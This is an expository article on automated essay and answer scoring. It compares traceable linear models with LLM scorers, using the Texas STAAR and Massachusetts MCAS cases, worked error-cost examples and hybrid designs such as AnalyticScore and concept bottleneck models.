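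In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific main reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. A lender using a linear model can identify these reasons by ranking the features by how far each lowered the applicant's score below a chosen baseline, while a lender using an LLM has to estimate them. The requirement covers credit, so it doesn't entitle exam candidates to reasons.

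### Texas: rescoring instead of reasons

Texas tests its school students with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores all written answers in English, and people then score at least a quarter of them. A person's score overrides the engine's. In spring 2024, the engine alone decided about 72% of 9.7 million scores on the reading and writing tests.

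Schools are challenging these scores more often. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the rescoring, and in 2026 they raised more than 13,300 scores. The computer had given 58% of the original scores and people 42%.

These figures don't show that the engine makes more mistakes than people. If the engine again decided about 72% of scores in 2026, it produced only 58% of the scores that were later raised, and answers first scored by a person were almost twice as likely to be raised. That comparison is unfair to the human scorers, because the engine passes them the unusual and borderline answers. Schools also choose which scores to contest, presumably the ones that look too low, and a second scorer will sometimes be more generous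 by chance.

Requests tripled while raised scores only doubled, so the share of requests that raised a score fell from roughly 31% to 21%. The growth in requests is therefore not evidence that scoring got worse either. This pattern fits the explanation of Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, whom Menchaca quotes as saying that more districts now know about the automated scoring and the review process.

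In a separate correction in 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit for very short typed answers, such as a word or a number. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that the essay engine had scored none of these answers. Neither that engine nor generative AI caused this larger set of errors.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes how the engine works. It measures features of writing quality, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. For an essay's ideas, and again for its language conventions, one model predicts the first human rater's score and another predicts the second's. The engine combines their probabilities and picks the most likely total. For short answers, a logistic regression combines the two models. The description gives no weights or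 model types, so an outsider can't tell how traceable the models' errors are.

Some scores come from simple rules that anyone can check. An essay of eight words or fewer gets a zero without human review, and so does one that copies at least 80% of its text from the question or reading passage. In grade 3, 9.6% of essays got a zero under the length rule alone.

State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI, and the agency told The Austin Chronicle that it is "not 'AI' such as ChatGPT". Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, answered that it still uses machine learning. Both statements are accurate. During the exam period, the contractor retrains the engine on a random sample of that year's human-scored answers and then rescores every answer, so the final scores come from models trained after testing began. Officials say that the engine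 doesn't learn from one response to the next.

For a parent, it makes little difference whether the engine is generative. The score report gives points and a performance level, and the remedy for a doubtful score is a human rescore, which the district requests. The district pays a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Even if every model in the engine were linear, a parent could not trace an error without access to the weights and feature values.

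Texas AFT, a teachers' union, worries that automated scoring already encourages teachers to coach students in formulaic writing, and publishing the weights would show teachers exactly what to coach. Texas could instead show each feature's contribution to the score only to a district that contests it, but some of the details would still spread.

### Massachusetts: an error that the checks missed

In 2025, an automated system misscored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school exams. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com article, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some students' scores didn't match their essays. Two scores seemed to be off, by one point and two points respectively. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who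 rescored it gave it 6.

The state had shared preliminary results with schools so that they could report problems, and this safeguard worked, but the routine human checks apparently did not. For grades 3 to 8, people give a second score to 10% of the essays. If those essays were chosen at random, they would have included roughly 140 misscored essays among some 75,000, or fewer than one in 500. Errors that rare barely change the average agreement between human and computer scores, even when a few are enormous.

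Large trials do not protect against such failures. The state tested automated scoring on hundreds of thousands of responses in the years before the engine came into use. A memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) describes very high agreement with expert scorers in the first pilot. Those results would not reveal a fault that appears later in one part of a working system.

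The only public explanation is a temporary "technical issue". The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that the engine learns from thousands of human-scored essays, but the document doesn't identify the type of model. Readers can't conclude from the word "AI" in the headline that an LLM was involved.

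A linear scorer might have made the fault quicker to diagnose. If, for example, the system had lost an essay's text before scoring it, the table of contributions would have shown a length of zero. But someone would have had to open the table, and a record of the text the scorer received would reveal the same fault in an LLM system.

### What refusing the accurate scorer costs

Keeping a traceable scorer can also harm people whom a more accurate scorer would have scored correctly. They are hard to identify because the rejected system never scores them.

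Suppose a linear model scores 15% of 100,000 texts incorrectly and an LLM scores 8% incorrectly, which is 15,000 errors against 8,000. If they share 3,000 of these errors, choosing the linear model gives wrong scores to 12,000 people whom the LLM would have scored correctly, while choosing the LLM does the same to 5,000 whom the linear model would have scored correctly. A different overlap would change the size of both groups, but the difference between them would still be 7,000.

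To match the large language model scorer's accuracy, developers must cut the linear model's 15,000 errors by 7,000, or about 47%. They must correct more than that if their repairs cause new errors. If every ten corrections cause three new errors, they need 10,000 corrections, or 67% of the original errors. If every ten cause five, they need 14,000, or 93%. Even correcting all 15,000 would not be enough if every ten corrections caused more than about 5.3 new errors.

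If each repair changes the weight of a word found in 0.1% of the texts, the developers need at least 70 perfect repairs. New weights also can't correct errors caused by the model's limits, so if those account for more than 8,000 of the errors, the developers have to add features as well.

The LLM's developers can also make repairs. If they reduce its error rate from 8% to 6%, the linear model's developers must remove 60% of its errors to catch up. But the initial gap may be much smaller, as it was in several of the topic-sorting comparisons. If the linear model's error rate is 9% and the LLM's is 8%, removing 11% of the linear model's errors closes the gap.

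### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, but in a qualifying exam, wrongly failing a candidate may do more harm than wrongly passing one. Suppose the linear model's 15,000 errors are 3,000 wrong fails and 12,000 wrong passes, while the harsher LLM's 8,000 errors are 5,000 wrong fails and 3,000 wrong passes. The table gives the total harm from each scorer's errors under different assumptions about how serious each kind is, with each error of the less serious kind counting as 1.

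| Relative cost of errors | Linear model | LLM scorer | Cut in the linear model's cost needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal | 15,000 | 8,000 | 47% |
| A wrong fail costs 2 times as much | 18,000 | 13,000 | 28% |
| A wrong fail costs 4.5 times as much | 25,500 | 25,500 | None |
| A wrong fail costs 10 times as much | 42,000 | 53,000 | None |
| A wrong pass costs 5 times as much | 63,000 | 20,000 | 68% |

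The linear model is the better choice here if a wrong fail is more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrong pass. In an exam for surgeons, a wrong pass might be the worse error, which would make the case for the LLM much stronger.

Before acting on such a table, the exam board should set the best pass mark for each scorer, then compare the scorers on held-out texts using those marks, because harshness is one of the easiest faults to correct. Lowering the LLM's pass mark would turn some wrong fails into correct passes but also cause more wrong passes, and it might restore the LLM's lead.

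Appeals can reduce the harm from an error, but they are unlikely to make up for a gap like this one. Suppose again that errors are equally harmful, but that one reversed on appeal does only a tenth of the harm. The linear model would then match the LLM's total harm if appeals reversed 52% of its errors and none of the LLM's. In Texas, the 64,489 requests in 2026 were less than 1% of the number of answers scored in spring 2024. Students get no benefit from appeals if their schools don't know to ask or don't want to risk the fee.

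An appeal can do more good if it helps uncover other errors with the same cause. In Massachusetts, a teacher complained about the scores of three essays, and about 1,400 scores were later corrected. When the cause is a bad weight on one feature in a linear model, the developer can list every text where that feature contributed heavily to the score, including texts whose writers never complained.

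## Can a scorer be both accurate and traceable?

A scorer can be both accurate and traceable to some extent. In the most developed design, an LLM answers narrow questions about a text and a linear model adds up the answers. In a test on short exam answers, this design scored about 0.06 lower in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) than the best opaque model. A developer can trace an error to the question that the LLM answered wrongly, but not to the reason it answered wrongly.

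### Narrow questions and a visible sum

Suppose an exam asks why bread dough rises and gives 0, 1 or 2 marks. One student writes that yeast makes bubbles, which get stuck in the stretchy dough. An LLM answers three yes-or-no questions about the student's response, and each yes adds a weight to the score. A linear model has learned these weights from answers marked by teachers.

| Question | Weight | LLM's reply | Contribution |
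|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer name yeast? | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Does it say that yeast gives off gas? | 1.6 | No | 0.0 |
| Does it say that the dough traps the gas? | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **1.9** |

A total of at least 1 earns one mark and a total of at least 2.5 earns two, so this student gets one. A teacher who thinks the answer deserves two can see that the second reply should be yes, because bubbles are gas. Correcting it raises the total to 3.5 and the mark to two.

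If a weight is wrong, the developer can change it, as with the weight on "Monday", and recalculate every mark from the stored replies without running the LLM again. If the question is badly worded, the developer can ask about "gas or bubbles" instead, but the LLM then has to answer the new question for every text. As long as each question has its own prompt, the replies to the other questions stay the same, so a text's mark can change only if the LLM's reply to the reworded question is different.

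The design is older than LLM scoring. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied it to images, with a neural network that predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the final label. The design lost little accuracy in grading knee X-rays and some in identifying birds.

### AnalyticScore

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, developed a scorer of this kind called AnalyticScore. They based it on four principles:

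- **Faithful:** the explanation describes the calculation that produced the score. Reasons written by an LLM fail this test.
- **Grounded:** the features are identifiable parts of the student's work, with meanings that people understand.
- **Traceable:** the scoring consists of defined steps with specified inputs.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can carry out any step and replace the program's result.

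For each exam question, GPT-4.1 reads the students' answers and lists 15 statements that they make. A second LLM then checks each answer for each statement. It gives a 2 for a direct paraphrase, a 1 for a partial one and a 0 for none, repeating the check until one label has come up three times. Finally, a linear model for ordered scores, which has a separate weight for each label of each statement (45 in all), adds up the 15 weights that apply to an answer and compares the total with learned thresholds. Only this last step uses human scores.

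Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on the ten science and reading questions in the ASAP-SAS set of short answers.

| Scorer | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with rubric | 0.78 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.75 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted with marked examples | 0.63 |
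| AnalyticScore, labels from Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings and word matches | 0.56 |

The fine-tuned models are the fairest comparison for AnalyticScore because they were trained on the same scored answers, while GPT-4.1 was given only ten examples for each possible score. AnalyticScore trailed the best fine-tuned model by 0.06 on average, and by 0 to 0.18 on individual questions. The gap was largest on a reading question where prompted GPT-4.1 also beat AnalyticScore.

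The model in the last row used the same 15 statements as AnalyticScore but detected them with embeddings and matching words instead of an LLM, and it scored 0.16 lower. Both classifiers were linear, so most of the difference probably came from the LLM's better recognition of the statements.

Kim and colleagues suspect that a sum is too simple for questions with complicated scoring logic, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose a rubric gives full marks for one similarity and one difference between two animals, but not for two similarities or two differences. As with "not good" and "not bad", no weights can work, because the combinations that deserve full marks and those that don't use the same weights. Adding the question "does the answer give both a similarity and a difference?" would solve the problem.

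### When a label doesn't mean what it says

An explanation such as "partial paraphrase of statement 6" is useful only if the LLM applies that label as a reader would. To check this, Kim and colleagues had seven people label 50 answer-statement pairs in each of three subject areas, and took the majority label for each pair. The fine-tuned Llama's labels matched these well overall, with a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 on informational texts and 0.81 on literature.

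The models performed much worse on the middle label, "partial paraphrase". Llama's F1 was only about 0.17 to 0.26, compared with at least 0.91 for "no paraphrase" and at least 0.61 for "direct paraphrase". Other LLMs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 on the middle label. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to the label's vague definition and rarity. The exact values are uncertain, and the published 95% intervals, mostly 0.01 or 0.02 wide, are implausibly narrow for 50 pairs.

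The linear model can score accurately even when the LLM's labels are wrong, because it learns its weights from those labels rather than from human ones. In science, GPT-4.1-mini labelled 12.6% of pairs as partial paraphrases, against an estimated 3.7% for people. People would therefore have labelled at least 70% of those pairs differently. If many of them were direct paraphrases, the linear model can learn a high weight for "partial" and still score accurately.

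This makes manual corrections less reliable. If a teacher changes a label from "direct" to "partial", the new score could be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, because the weight for "partial" reflects how the LLM uses that label, not what the teacher means by it. Training the weights on human labels would avoid this but would require far more human work. Dropping the middle label might also help, though some detail would be lost.

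Another design may improve accuracy by making its concept labels less truthful. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trains a language model to score concepts and adds a linear layer that predicts the class from those scores. The training targets come from the similarity between each text's embedding and each concept's embedding. If a concept belongs to a different class from the text, its target is set to zero. This correction raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, enough to match fine-tuned opaque models. But it can also teach the model something false. If "good acting" belongs to the positive class, a hostile film review that praises the acting gets a target of zero for that concept. A reader can still trace the prediction to the concept scores, but the score for "good acting" will be wrong.

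### Splitting an overall verdict into features

Essays are harder to reduce to a list of statements. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, start from overall verdicts instead. An LLM judge compares two essays, picks the better one and lists the qualities in which it is ahead. Another LLM groups these descriptions into shared features, such as control of the thesis. A statistical model then estimates each essay's score on each feature, using the formula

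P(first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ + β)

Here σ is the logistic function, each Δ is the first essay's lead on one feature, and β is the judge's preference for whichever essay comes first. If the first essay leads by 0.9 on thesis and 0.4 on organisation but trails by 0.3 on grammar, the sum is 1.0. If β is zero, the first essay then has a 73% chance of winning. Under a second formula, the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the winner has a bigger lead on it.

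Arnaudo and colleagues tried this with four LLM judges on 100 essays from ELLIPSE and 100 from ASAP 2.0, with each essay taking part in 40 comparisons. They summed each essay's feature scores, and the rank correlation between these totals and human scores was 0.89 to 0.92 on ELLIPSE and 0.77 to 0.86 on ASAP 2.0. The sample was balanced across score levels, which makes essays easier to rank than in an ordinary class. The method also corrects for position bias. The largest β had a magnitude of 2.6, enough for a judge to choose the essay in its favoured position 93% of the time when two essays are equally good.

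The evidence supports an essay's total score better than the division of that total among features. The predicted winner depends only on the totals, so moving a point from an essay's grammar score to its organisation score changes none of the predicted verdicts. The division therefore rests on which features the judges mentioned. On comparisons left out of the fitting, the estimated leads reduced the squared error in predicting mentions by only 3% to 23%, compared with assuming that each judge mentions each feature at a fixed rate.

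The judges also had to give the verdict before the qualities, so their written reasons cannot have influenced the verdict. The feature scores add up exactly to the fitted total, but they summarise the LLM's stated reasons and do not break down its calculation. The scores can still help compare judges. On ASAP 2.0, thesis control had about the same importance for all four (0.94 to 1.01), while the importance of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11.

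In another experiment, Arnaudo and colleagues used discovered features in an ordinary linear model. An LLM rated replies in online debates on 16 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, and the linear model predicted which of two replies had changed someone's mind. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a linear model using 3,072 embedding numbers and 56.9% for an LLM asked directly. Using named features did not measurably reduce accuracy, but there was little accuracy to lose, since choosing by word count alone was right 59.3% of the time. Each figure is uncertain by about three points.

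### A linear model on the LLM's internal numbers

A linear model can also use embeddings directly, so nobody has to choose features. Buckmann and Hill (2025) did this for 17 sentence classification tasks, including sentiment, irony and spam, in the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*. They gave Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, each sentence with a question about it and took the 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each number.

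With 100 training examples, the regression had an average accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for Llama's own written answers. Its lead over GPT-4 came from a few tasks. It was ahead on only six of the 17, but by wide margins, such as 0.97 against 0.72 on clickbait. Without the task of identifying attitudes to atheism, where GPT-4 scored 0.47, the lead shrinks from about 3 points to 1. With more examples, the regression beat GPT-4 on 13 tasks.

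GPT-4 was a leading model when the work was done in late 2023, and a current LLM would probably do better. But the argument about labelled data doesn't depend on the model, because anyone who uses a prompted LLM needs labelled texts to check it. A hundred texts is a small sample for this, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.18 wide at an observed accuracy of 0.75. Buckmann and Hill point out that the same texts could train and test a regression.

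Readers can't interpret the contributions of these unnamed numbers, so Buckmann and Hill delete one word at a time from a sentence and measure how the score changes. Unlike in a bag-of-words model, the result applies only to that sentence, and the effects of deleting several words don't necessarily add up.

Deletion can also produce nonsense. Removing "fell" from "net sales fell by 5%" leaves "net sales by 5%", and the model's output for this may be weak evidence of how it processed the original. On 30 financial sentences, the rank correlation between the deletion effects and one annotator's view of each word was only 0.31. Deleting whole grammatical phrases raised the correlation to 0.66. The effects were fairly stable when Buckmann and Hill trained the regression on different samples, so the effects can help reveal a spurious feature. But stability and agreement with people do not show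 that an explanation is complete.

This design may be accurate because an LLM's activations, the numbers it computes internally, contain information that its answers leave out. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) found that a linear regression on activations also estimated economic statistics, such as county unemployment, better than the LLMs' written answers did. Limiting a scorer to named questions removes the opaque activations but may therefore discard useful information too.

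### Giving the features to the LLM

The order can also be reversed, so that a program measures the features and an LLM produces the score, but then the score is no longer a visible sum. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, put ten measurements of each essay into the prompt and told the LLM that higher values usually meant higher scores. On ASAP, an older collection of school essays, average QWK rose from 0.454 to 0.492 for Mistral 7B but fell from 0.499 to 0.488 for GPT-4.

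All ten measurements are counts, such as words, sentences and nouns, which mostly rise with an essay's length. The instruction may therefore have led Mistral to reward length more. A reader can see the counts but not how much each one affected the score. Changing a count in the prompt without changing the essay would at least show whether the LLM used that count.

Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, inserted tags into the essays, using one model to mark claims, evidence and other parts of the argument and another to find language errors. A small fine-tuned language model then scored the tagged essays. With argument tags, average QWK rose from 0.860 to 0.868, and the worst of ten training runs with them beat the best run without them. Tags for language errors alone brought no gain (0.858).

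The gain is small but seems real, and the tags can also serve as feedback to students. They let a teacher check part of the process, such as whether the program mistook a rebuttal for a claim. To find out whether such a mistake lowered the score, the teacher would have to correct the tag and run the scorer again.

### Routing the unclear cases

Routing divides the texts between the two scorers without changing either. The linear model classifies the clear cases, and texts near its threshold t, with scores between t − δ and t + δ, go to an LLM or a person. A larger δ sends more texts to the second scorer.

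*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested this method with probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's activations. Beyond a certain point, sending more texts to the LLM increased the error rate, because the LLM was wrong more often than the probe on the additional texts. The measurements were too uncertain to locate that point precisely.

Setting the cut-off δ also takes a lot of labelled data. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that in some cases an earlier method for setting δ often missed its quality target, because the samples used are usually small.

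The savings vary widely even with a more capable first stage. On five of seven test sets with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch could match the best LLM judge for 10% to 59% of its cost by having a decision model score the texts it was confident about. On the other two, they had to send at least 99.6% of the texts to the judge. They chose the best cut-off in hindsight, so real savings would probably be smaller. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) estimates a median accuracy of 0.944 when a human reviewer takes every item on which the decision model's confidence is below 0.9.

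When harder texts are routed to an LLM, the share of errors that are traceable is smaller than the share of texts the linear model scores. Suppose the linear model scores 75,000 of 100,000 texts and gets 4% of them wrong, while the LLM gets 12% of the harder 25,000 wrong. Each makes 3,000 errors, so half of all errors are opaque even though the LLM scored only a quarter of the texts.

The linear model also never passes on its confident mistakes, such as the score of −5 for "not bad". People checking a random sample of the clear cases would find such errors, and the developer could then trace each one to the weights that caused it.

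The second scorer can also help train the first. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a system in which a small model scores pages using word features, an LLM labels the pages the small model is unsure about, and the small model trains on those labels. People review the labels in which the LLM is least confident. Over time, fewer pages go to the LLM, but the small model can also learn the LLM's confident mistakes. If the small model is linear, a developer could trace such a mistake to a feature, but would still not know why the LLM made it.

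### What stays opaque

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the step from concepts to the final class is explainable but the step from text to concepts is not. How much this matters depends on how easily a person can check the concepts. A teacher can quickly see whether an answer says that yeast gives off gas, and can correct the LLM's reply without knowing why it was wrong. But a rating of 3 out of 5 for "strength of argument" is almost as hard to check as an overall score.

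Asking an LLM narrow questions produces more replies to check. If it labels each of 15 statements correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, 54% of answers will have at least one wrong label. Many of these errors won't change the score, so it makes sense to start with the labels that would move the total across a threshold if they were wrong.

A different problem with broad questions is that the LLM may not answer them separately. The shared control over scores that Huang and colleagues found suggests this. If a good overall impression raises the answers on grammar, organisation and argument together, the linear model counts that impression three times. The table of contributions would then look detailed but contain little separate information.

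The questions can also miss part of what the exam is meant to measure. An answer that says the yeast boils the water, gives off gas and fills the dough with trapped bubbles would get a yes to all three questions about bread, and full marks despite the false claim. AnalyticScore finds its statements in students' answers, so the statements can include common misconceptions and give them negative weights. A rare mistake or an unusually good point may be left off the list of 15.

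Leaving the choice of questions to an LLM adds to this risk. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that off-the-shelf LLMs wrote rubrics that matched human-written ones poorly, though retrieving relevant material for the LLMs helped. In a test by Arnaudo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 read 200 artificial cover letters and listed the features that distinguished them. It found 13 of the 16 features the researchers had planted. Comparing the letters in pairs found all 16 but cost $3.45 instead of $0.26. Real essays come with no such list to check against, but developers can look for texts that received the same replies but different human scores, and ask what the human raters noticed.

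Some questions may not need an LLM. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), logistic regression on words and runs of characters, trained separately for each of six tasks, got 89.9% of 1,008 items right, compared with 84.2% for a small fine-tuned language model called Laya. A word-based model could probably tell whether an answer names yeast, and its errors would be traceable to the words. The LLM would then be needed only for questions that depend on meaning, such as whether the bubbles "stuck in the stretchy dough" count as trapped gas.
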